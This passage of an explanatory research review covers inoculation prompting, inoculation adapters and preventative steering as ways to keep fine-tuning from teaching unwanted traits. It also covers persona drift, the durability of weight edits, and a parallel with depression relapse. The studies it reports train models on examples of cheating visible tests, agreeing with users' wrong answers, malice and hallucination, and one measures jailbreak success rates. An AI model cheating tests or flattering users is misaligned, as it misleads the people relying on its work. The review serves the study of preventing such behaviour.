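Wichers and colleagues looked more closely at whether the model still learns something useful. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programming problems whose sample solutions all cheated by returning the one value that the visible test checked for. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass this test, and some also asked for it to fail on other inputs. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than before training. It had probably learned to follow instructions and write proper code even from the cheating examples.

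In another experiment, the training data were restaurant reviews, and every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. The best prompt described this pattern and recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost on reviews with the opposite pattern.

### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

The proposed explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the trait, so training has little reason to build it into the weights. Fine-tuning changes weights in order to make the training answers more probable. Suppose a single number z inside the model determines the probability p that it answers in Spanish, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the training answer is in Spanish, the loss is −log p, and gradient descent pushes z upward with a force of

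−∂L/∂z = 1 − p.

The push toward Spanish is 0.99 if the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, but only 0.05 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 95%. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push toward capitals stays strong.

Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the result. Let T* be the level of a trait in the training answers and Tₚ the level that the untrained model shows when it has the prompt. The change in the trait after training, measured without the prompt, is then

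ΔT = k(T* − Tₚ),

where k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is gone. For example, suppose the training answers score 90 for flattery, and the model scores 10 by itself and 80 with the prompt. Ordinary training adds 80 points. With the prompt and k = 0.9, training adds only 9.

The formula predicts that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly will protect better. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly each prompt elicited the unwanted behavior before training and compared that with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users' wrong answers and for cheating by Mixtral, another language model. This is useful to developers because testing prompts on a model before fine-tuning takes much less compute than fine-tuning with each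 of them.

The formula also helps explain some failures. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on playful, brief answers, inoculating against brevity left the playfulness almost intact. But when it was trained on empathetic, playful answers, inoculating against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy. Asking for playful answers tends to produce empathetic ones too, so the prompt already elicited both traits.

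Tan and colleagues tested the explanation differently, by changing what a prompt means to the model. They first taught Qwen2.5 7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an inoculation as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals.

Something other than elicitation must contribute, because inoculation worked on Qwen 2 even though none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat on the programming problems. Using an example of a cheating solution as the prompt also protected Mixtral well, without making it cheat beforehand.

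Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose that the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. They found that even an arbitrary prompt could have this effect if it stayed the same throughout training. This can also suppress the wanted trait, because the model ties everything it learns to the prompt. Varying the prompt's wording brought back the wanted trait but also increased the unwanted one.

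How much the prompt's role as a cue matters seems to depend on the setup. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers. Random and neutral prompts left at least 95% of the learned malice in place, so a cue alone wasn't enough to prevent it. But most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The effect of inoculation probably depends partly on what the prompt says and partly on its role as a cue.

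### Where inoculation prompting fails

If the model has tied a trait to a prompt, similar prompts may bring the trait back. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts sharing only a keyword or a sentence structure with the inoculation prompt could do this, and so could even a direct negation, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant".

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce this leakage with a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples made up 5% of the data but were repeated to fill 25% of the training run. They came with varied ordinary prompts, while all the other examples had the inoculation prompt. The model therefore sees during training how it should behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. Across six setups, this led to less leakage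 and preserved more of the wanted trait on average.

Training a model out of a bad behavior also doesn't necessarily teach it the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a model should give the right answer, not just stop agreeing with a user's false claim. Inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on problems about greatest common divisors. Results from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers, are mixed too. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment in one company's training, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which inoculation only partly protected against the cheating itself.

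Inoculation also has little effect when the prompt can't elicit the trait, apart from exceptions like the Qwen 2 result. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. In the first, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher the model didn't know, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. In the second, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to write when prompted. In the third, the model had not been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests.

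### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché and colleagues' solution is to train the unwanted trait into a LoRA update first. They call this an inoculation adapter, and it takes the place of the prompt. During the main training run, a layer computes

h' = (W + BᵤAᵤ + BA)h + b.

The inoculation adapter, BᵤAᵤ, carries the unwanted trait and stays frozen. Training updates only the task adapter, BA. Because the model already shows the trait, training pushes BA less toward learning it. The developer then deletes BᵤAᵤ and keeps BA.

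An inoculation adapter requires only that training can produce the trait, not that the model can show it on request. In the cipher experiment, models with an inoculation adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although they had never seen an unencoded French word in training. The adapters also suppressed hate speech and were the only method that partly suppressed sycophancy in the third model. A random adapter of the same size had about as little effect as ordinary fine-tuning, so the adapter's content matters.

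The inoculation adapter can be trained on examples from a different subject, which makes the method more practical. But the basic version preserves less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting does. Versions that learn when to turn the adapter down preserve more, though some of the hidden triggers return. Averaged over nine setups, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

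### Preventative steering

A steering vector can serve the same purpose as the prompt or the adapter. The developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Runjin Chen and others introduced this method, preventative steering, in a 2025 paper on persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate.

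In the cake example, the toy layer outputs (1, 1) for cake, and the training data would teach it to output (1, 3), which leads to the unwanted answer "450". If the developer adds mv = (0, 2) during training, the output is already (1, 3), so the loss is zero and the weights don't change. When the developer removes the vector after training, the layer outputs (1, 1) again.

If the developer adds (0, 3) instead, the output is (1, 4), which overshoots the target. Training lowers the second entry by 1 to compensate. When the developer removes the vector, the output is (1, 0), which is further from "450" than before training. A strong enough vector can therefore reverse a trait as well as prevent it.

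Grant and colleagues found this pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5 7B, when they compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting. They set the strengths of the two methods so that both did similar damage to a harmless trait in the same data. Ordinary training on malicious answers led to a malice score of 91.7 out of 100, compared with 33.3 under preventative steering and 31.6 under inoculation prompting. When the model was already malicious, its score after further training was 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than with ordinary training, but inoculation with a set of three prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better, but still much worse than steering.

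The loss also changed as the toy layer suggests. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if the prompts account for the trait. The steering vector lowered the loss only at low strengths and raised it to 3.97 at the strength used in the comparison, where training was counteracting the vector. Forcing the gradient to push against malice at every layer, without a vector, reduced the malice score from 90.0 to 0.5 in a shorter training run. But only removing the part of the gradient along the malice direction left the score at 89.6, so preventing a direct push toward the trait isn't enough.

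### Steering during training or afterwards

The alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the persona vector when the model is in use. Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its knowledge cutoff, using 20 question-and-answer conversations per fact. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts can have the unwanted side effect of making it more likely to invent them.

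| Method | Strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | About 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering in use | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering the model during use also substantially lowered its score on a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering hardly changed it. This is probably because subtracting the vector during use makes any statement that resembles a hallucination less likely, including the new facts. Preventative steering applies the vector during training, so training can adjust the weights to keep the facts.

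This adjustment can have its own side effects. If the toy layer's training data also include bread, whose correct output is (1, 0), adding (0, 2) makes that output wrong. Training corrects the error, so when the vector is later removed, the output for bread becomes (1, −2).

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether preventative steering affects how often models refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination. In Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest preventative steering reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed at 77.3. The side effect was much larger than the intended effect. It was welcome in this case, partly because the fine-tuning data had weakened the model's refusals. With sycophancy vectors, the changes were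 smaller and their direction differed between safety tests. Scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so they did not reveal these side effects.

The weak effect on hallucination seems to conflict with Chen and Arditi's result. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one, and the two studies used different training data.

Preventative steering doesn't always beat inoculation prompting either. On Llama 3.1 8B, Grant and colleagues measured a malice score of 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with prompting. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) found that steering did at least as well as prompting. But in two of their experiments, only 1.4% and 2.6% of answers were misaligned to begin with, so there was little misalignment for either method to reduce. Steering had a clearer advantage in their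 language experiments. Subtracting a Spanish vector during training made the model learn more Spanish, as the theory predicts. The instruction "never speak Spanish" should have done the same, but it made the model learn less, perhaps because mentioning Spanish still activates the model's representation of it.

### Levels as parts of one intervention

Putting "You always speak in Spanish" in a model's prompt makes it speak Spanish, but including the sentence only during training can keep the model from speaking Spanish later. The sentence's effect therefore can't be expressed as a single number and compared with the effect of fine-tuning. Testing each method separately would miss this, so an experiment has to vary the training prompt and the prompt in use independently and measure every combination.

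In their programming experiments with Qwen 2, Wichers and colleagues also tried training the model without any special instruction, then asking for a general solution when it was in use. This prevented cheating less well than every one of the inoculation prompts, which asked the model to cheat during training.

In Woodward's terms, the link between training data and later behavior is unstable, because it depends on the prompt and activations during training. Describing a model only as "trained on Spanish answers" leaves out a condition that determines whether it will answer in Spanish. When an inoculated model answers in English, the deleted prompt and the weights are both causes of the answer, because the prompt changed how training updated the weights, which then produced the answer.

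Psychiatrists also combine levels when they prescribe a drug along with psychotherapy. The usual trial compares the combination with each treatment alone, which shows whether patients do better with both. A closer parallel to inoculation would be giving patients a drug only during therapy sessions, to change what they learn there, and measuring their symptoms after they have stopped taking it.

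## Which changes last?

A patient who recovers from depression on medication may relapse after stopping the pills, or while still taking them. A change to a language model can also wear off in several ways, and a method that passes one test of durability may fail another. Four tests matter in practice:

1. Does the effect continue after the developer stops intervening?
2. Does it last through a long conversation?
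3. Does it survive further training on something else?
4. Does it carry over when a newer model replaces the old one?

Some of the answers follow from how the methods work. In the table below, an edit or a training run counts as finished once the weights have changed.

| Method | After the intervention stops | In a long conversation | After later training | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
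| Prompting | Ends, apart from earlier answers still in the conversation | The text stays, but other text competes with it | The text stays the same, but the model may respond to it differently | The same text still works as input |
| Activation steering | Ends, with the same exception | The same vector acts at every token | The vector stays the same, but the activations may have moved | Someone has to compute a new vector |
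| Weight editing | Continues | The weights stay the same | Training may overwrite the edit | Someone has to compute a new edit |
| Fine-tuning | Continues | The weights stay the same | Training may overwrite the change | Someone has to train again, perhaps on the same data |

Weight changes do best on the first test and prompts on the last. For long conversations and later training, the table shows only what could go wrong, and measuring how much actually goes wrong requires experiments.

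### Personas in long conversations

A system prompt stays in the text throughout a conversation, but its share of the model's attention tends to shrink as the text grows. If an attention head spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 300-token prompt would receive half of it in a 600-token conversation and 3% in a 10,000-token one. Real heads don't do this, but in 2024 Kenneth Li and others proposed that a similar decline makes models drift away from their instructions. They saw significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B conversed with itself, as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes.

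*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. A judge model rated how well each reply fitted the character. When the user asked for help, the ratings had clearly dropped by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews the drop became clear only in the last rounds.

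As the personas faded, the models went back to their normal behavior. By the end of the dialogues, their answers contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguish a persona's answers from those of the same model without one. Even the longest dialogues were well within the models' context limits, so the loss wasn't caused by the prompt being cut off. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some. Many real conversations last seven rounds, though hardly any last 100.

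More recent models have the same problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without further prompting, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

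The researchers also tried several ways of slowing the decline, and measured its rate from the second rating onward.

| What the model received during the conversation | Score at the last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The whole persona description again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
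| A new instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 18.9 | 87% |

For the last method, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences on what to correct. The 87% may be too high, because the corrections and the final score were based on the same questionnaire. Making corrections only after the score had dropped worked no better overall than making them on a fixed schedule.

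Each reminder stayed in the model's context for only one reply. When the researchers repeated the whole description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points between ratings without one. The second figure includes the early decline, before any reminders. The benefit of a prompt can therefore disappear within a few turns of removing it. The original description was in the context all along, and Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked directly. The models seem to have kept the information but used it less.

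Behavior learned in training can also drift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's activations move from those of its default persona, the helpful assistant that its developers trained. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, with another model playing the user. The activations stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the next one starts from the default.

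Training on long conversations may help. Leins and colleagues cite work by Marwa Abdulhai and others, who rewarded models for staying consistent over many turns and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

None of these experiments tested steering. A steering vector doesn't compete for attention, so a longer conversation shouldn't dilute it in the same way. However, in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the effect of steering stays constant while the effect of examples grows with their number. If that holds in ordinary conversation, enough contrary examples could outweigh a vector of fixed strength. But the steered model's own answers would also count as examples and would reinforce the vector.

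### Editing followed by fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone has already edited. Cheng and colleagues studied what happens to the edits after fine-tuning in 254 configurations, which combined several models, three editing methods, up to 10,000 edits and three kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data, mostly commonsense multiple-choice questions, was unrelated to the edited facts.

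Most edits became less reliable. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA fine-tuning. The paper's text calls this the largest drop, but its results include larger ones. Fine-tuning all the weights of the same edited model left only 24% of the edits working. On GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights lowered the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits only from 99.3% to 99.0%. The number of weights that training can change is therefore a poor predictor of how many edits it will destroy. The training data also matters. After 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, 90% still worked following training on common-sense questions, but only 76% following training on a dataset that requires more factual knowledge.

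A success rate can hide changes in individual edits, so Cheng and colleagues also define an edit flip ratio:

flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning).

Suppose 80 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 20 of those fail, but 10 of the others start to work. The success rate drops by only 10 points, to 70%, while the flip ratio is 20/80, or 25%. In one real case, an edit was meant to make GPT name English as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States", and gave the intended answer only after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The researchers suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, and that fine-tuning had removed a conflicting edit.

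The flip ratio is a good idea for a measure, but the paper's values aren't reliable because they are hard to reconcile with its success rates. The highest flip ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. But the success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have failed if both measures count the same edits. In another case, every edit worked before fine-tuning and 99% worked afterwards, so the flip ratio should be 1%, but the paper gives 6.82%.

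Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers still undid many edits, though they had expected the edits to survive. With AlphaEdit on Llama 2, the edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits and from 100% to 60% for 1,000. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it somewhat further, to 66% and 58%.

They also conclude that fine-tuning some of the layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but the figures they use for all layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to their results for a different model, GPT-2 XL. Their main results for Llama 2 are 61–66% and 52–57% with LoRA and a variant of it. By those figures, fine-tuning all the layers removes at least about as many edits as fine-tuning some of them.

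An edit can fail even if its own layer stays the same, because earlier layers produce the key that triggers it. If training changes those layers, the subject may no longer produce a matching key. This might also help explain why AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can freely overwrite the null space, where AlphaEdit puts its changes, because ordinary text makes little use of it. But when gradient descent updates a matrix directly, it changes the matrix only along directions that the training inputs use. Training on text that made no use of the null space would not change the edit, so a change in the keys seems at least as likely an explanation.

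### Why facts from pretraining last longer

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts a model had learned in pretraining, the initial training on general text. They changed 50 facts, checked that every change had worked, and then fine-tuned the model on data with related text removed. They also tested 100 unedited facts the model knew clearly from the start.

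After being trained to follow instructions, Llama 3 8B still gave the new answer for 37% of the facts edited with ROME, 63% of those edited by fine-tuning a single layer, and 82% of those edited with MALMEN, a method in which a second network learns to compute the weight changes. MALMEN's edits were still less durable than the facts the model had learned in pretraining. Accuracy on the edited facts fell from 100% to 82% during the later training, while accuracy on unedited facts hardly changed. Accuracy on unedited facts also ended at about 82%, but it had already dropped from 100% to about 80% during editing.

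A strong initial effect was no sign that an edit would last. In GPT-2 XL, ROME gave the new answers a probability above 99%, much higher than the model gave to facts from pretraining, but most of the edits faded sooner than those facts. When Wen and Zhang edited the model to say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, the probability of "Apple" rose to 99.2%. It fell to 30% after less than half a pass of training on unrelated web text, and by the end of training "Apple" was no longer among the three most likely answers.

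"Microsoft", the true answer, didn't come back either. The fine-tuned model preferred "Intel". Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern after editing a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". An edit's damage to the original fact can thus remain after the new fact is gone, so a developer who wants the original answer back should reverse the edit instead of relying on fine-tuning to remove it.

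Wen and Zhang propose that facts learned in pretraining last because they appear in the training data in many different wordings, which probably spreads them over many layers. An edit uses one pattern of words and changes only one or a few layers. Their results with different training data fit the part of this explanation about wording. ROME's edits survived best when the later training consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits, and did worse with web text, film reviews and instructions.

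To test the second part, Wen and Zhang froze some layers during the later training. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edits to an early layer lasted as well as pretraining facts when only the layers after the 40th could change. This froze the layers around the edit too, so the keys changed little if at all. Cheng and colleagues found that edits faded even when the edited layers stayed fixed, but they trained all the other layers, presumably including those before the edit.

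If variety makes facts durable, synthetic document fine-tuning should produce longer-lasting facts than ROME does, because it presents a claim in thousands of ways. Facts implanted this way hold up fairly well under argument. But arguing with a model doesn't change its weights, so this isn't evidence that the facts would survive further training. Later training can also weaken a model's safety training.

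### Replacing the model

Companies often replace their models, and a new model usually has different weights and sometimes different numbers of layers and activations. A steering vector, an edit or a LoRA update computed for the old model has no meaning in the new one. Developers can still use a prompt written for the old model, though it may work less well. For example, Leins and colleagues gave the same persona descriptions, unchanged, to four models from different companies.

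Developers can repeat an edit on the new model, but it may not work. When Cheng and colleagues tried to edit a DeepSeek model, only 20% of the edits worked in a set of 1,000, and 0.4% in a set of 10,000, even though they used causal tracing to choose the layers. They left the model out of their main comparison. Training data are easier to reuse, since documents or conversations that worked for training one model usually work for another.

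Fine-tuning a model may also make a steering vector less accurate. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing did, so it would be wise to retest an old vector before relying on it.

### Relapse after therapy and medication

For decades, psychiatrists have studied what happens when an intervention stops, which is the first of the four tests. In *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications*, Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005) treated patients with moderate to severe depression for 16 weeks, randomly assigning 60 to cognitive therapy and 120 to antidepressants, usually paroxetine. About 58% of each group improved enough to enter the follow-up stage.

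The 35 patients who had improved with therapy then stopped it, except for up to three more sessions during the year. The researchers randomly divided the 69 who had improved on medication. Half continued to take it, and the other half switched to identical placebo pills over four to six weeks. Neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew who was taking which.

| Treatment during the following year | Patients | Relapsed within the year (adjusted) |
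|---|---|---|
| Therapy ended | 35 | 30.8% |
| Medication continued | 34 | 47.2% |
| Medication replaced by placebo | 35 | 76.2% |

Patients who had finished therapy relapsed much less often than those who had come off medication. They also relapsed less often than those who stayed on it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the second year, everyone who had remained well stopped treatment. Depression returned in 17.3% of the former therapy patients and 53.6% of those who had taken medication throughout the first year, though these groups had only 20 and 14 patients.

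A review of other trials found a smaller difference in the same direction. Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, reviewed 19 trials, not including the one by Hollon and colleagues, that followed patients for at least a year after treatment ended. In the pooled results, the risk of relapse or recurrence after psychotherapy was 0.58 times the risk after medication (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.89). If 50 of 100 patients relapsed after medication, about 29 would relapse after therapy. Most of the individual trials found no significant difference, and for many of them the reviewers had too little information to judge quality.

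The difference may partly reflect harm from stopping medication. Withdrawal can cause symptoms that resemble depression, and counting them as relapses will make therapy look better. Hollon and colleagues reduced this risk by lowering the dose gradually and, in the first month, by requiring three weeks of symptoms instead of two to count as a relapse.

These precautions don't rule out a slower effect. Hollon (2020), in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?*, considers the possibility that antidepressants suppress symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode, which would leave patients at greater risk once they stop. Therapy might then have no lasting effect of its own and only avoid this harm. The comparison with patients who stayed on medication helps here because none of them had come off the drug. Therapy patients did at least as well, but the trial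 had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have stayed well anyway.

Only patients who improve enter the second stage, and the two treatments may help different people. In the 2005 trial, patients with personality disorders were more likely to improve on medication than with therapy, and they were also the most likely to relapse when the medication stopped. The medication group may therefore have entered the second stage with more patients at high risk of relapse.

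It is harder to explain why a later trial of 452 patients found no lasting benefit from adding cognitive therapy to medication. Hollon suggests that the medication may interfere with what patients learn in therapy, and points to a similar result in panic disorder. But in Voderholzer and colleagues' pooled results, patients who had received both treatments relapsed less often than those who had received medication alone.

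The 76.2% relapse rate after withdrawal is also unusually high. *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder* pools 40 studies with 8,890 patients. In those studies, 39.7% of patients who switched to placebo relapsed, compared with 20.9% of those who stayed on medication. Therapy probably has a lasting advantage over discontinued medication, but the 2005 trial by itself likely exaggerates the size of that advantage.

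### Do deeper changes last longer?

Deeper changes last longer when the developer stops intervening, because changes to weights stay and changes to activations or prompts don't. When a new model arrives, the prompt lasts longest because it is the only one of the three that can be moved across unchanged. Later training also erased most of ROME's edits in Llama 3, whereas it can't erase a sentence from a system prompt. In long conversations, models returned from prompted personas to their trained behavior during ordinary tasks, but they also drifted from their trained behavior when the user talked about emotional problems.

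In psychiatry, a drug acts more directly on the brain's chemistry than a conversation about beliefs does, yet the effect of therapy appears to last longer after treatment ends. Any lasting effect must leave some trace in the brain, so the fact that therapy changes the brain through learning doesn't show that it is the deeper treatment. Without a way to measure depth before seeing how long an effect lasts, calling therapy deeper only restates that its effect lasts longer.

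It is more useful to ask whether the intervention has to be present to work. Paroxetine acts while it is in the body, much as a steering vector acts while the developer adds it. A patient who has learned in therapy to question a belief can keep doing so without the therapist. Among changes that remain, the variety of the training examples may matter more than the location of the change. Researchers could test this by implanting the same facts in three copies of a model, using ROME for the first, fine-tuning on one repeated sentence for the second, and fine-tuning on varied documents for the third. After making sure that all three copies answered equally well, they would train them on the same unrelated data. All three methods change weights, so if the facts from varied documents lasted longest, causal level couldn't be the reason.

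## Does a successful intervention reveal what caused the behavior?

A successful intervention shows that changing X can change a behavior, but it doesn't by itself show that X is how the system normally produces that behavior. Adding a vector may make a model refuse a request even if the model doesn't use that vector when it refuses on its own. Similarly, a drug that raises serotonin may relieve a patient's depression even if low serotonin didn't cause it.

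If intervening on X changes a model's behavior, that is enough to make X a cause of the behavior on Woodward's account. Saying that X produced the original behavior also implies that X was at work before anyone intervened, that the behavior depended on it, and that no rival explanation fits the evidence equally well. An alarm clock can wake a man who normally wakes at sunrise, but it doesn't explain why he woke on mornings when he hadn't set it.

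### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME and the methods based on it rely on a version of this inference. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that recall a fact, then edited the weights there. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption fact by fact.

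After adding noise to a sentence's subject, Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward contributions of five adjacent layers at a time. They expressed the recovered probability of the right answer as a fraction of what the noise had removed:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised).

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.6, the tracing effect at those layers would be (0.6 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65.

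They scored each edit in a similar way, by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores about 0.95.

The test used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Hase and colleagues edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well editing worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation would be positive. ROME and MEMIT also work well even though they make their changes in layers 4 to 9 and the tracing effect for many facts peaked outside those layers.

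The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Edits therefore worked about equally well across facts, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

Other experiments left more room. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with four other tasks:

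- bringing back the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy
- erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely
- strengthening a fact the model already knew
- forcing the right answer even though the subject was noisy, which is the task most like tracing itself

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link with tracing was strongest when fine-tuning was used to force the right answer from a noisy subject. The result for erasing is more surprising, since one would expect to have to find a fact before removing it.

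Hase and colleagues propose that each layer adds its contribution to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer caused the original behavior. They acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. Swapping a model's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

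Tracing did identify a good token to edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information and editing shows where a change is effective. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm a tracing result. They tested only short factual prompts in English, on models with at most six billion weights, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge.

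### When tracing and editing agree

How well tracing predicts where an edit will succeed depends on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a fully blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. They tried a four-layer edit at different depths and compared its success at each depth with the tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

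In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early and middle layers, but edits to much later layers still worked. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this difference, because two other methods of locating facts, one using gradients and one setting the outputs of feed-forward networks to zero, gave nearly the same pattern as tracing.

The correlation of 0.98 is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts which individual facts are easy to edit at a given layer. Tracing could identify a good range of layers for a model without predicting how easy a particular fact is to edit. But someone who had tested only LLaDA might have concluded that tracing finds the best layers to edit in general. Park and Jo instead chose the layers for each model by trying them.

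Finding the right place to edit also didn't guarantee success, because location was only one part of how LLaDA produced its answer. When the new answer was one token long, 92% of edits worked, but with four tokens only 27% did. In Llama 3, an ordinary model of the same size, the success rate fell only from 98% to 89%. The edit had been fitted to a completely blank answer, but LLaDA also has to continue from partly filled ones. Fitting the edit to those states as well, at the same layer, raised the success rate for four tokens to 73%.

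### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their experiments allow. They sort causal claims using Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder, where evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | What remains open |
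|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | A classifier predicts refusal from the activations | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Steering the model, or replacing some activations | Whether the model normally refuses this way, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
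| Counterfactual | The model complied with one particular harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | The same run with one thing changed, plus an account of what stays fixed | Whether the answer applies to other prompts |

Changing a prompt, replacing activations and editing weights are all interventions, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. They act on different variables, but an experiment on weights is not stronger evidence than an experiment on prompts just because it acts deeper in the model.

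A successful intervention shows that a change is sufficient to alter the behavior under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the behavior requires the changed component, because the model may be able to produce the same output in other ways. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a working steering vector as a control handle. To claim that the model uses such a vector to represent refusal, one would also need evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines with the rest of the computation as the claim predicts.

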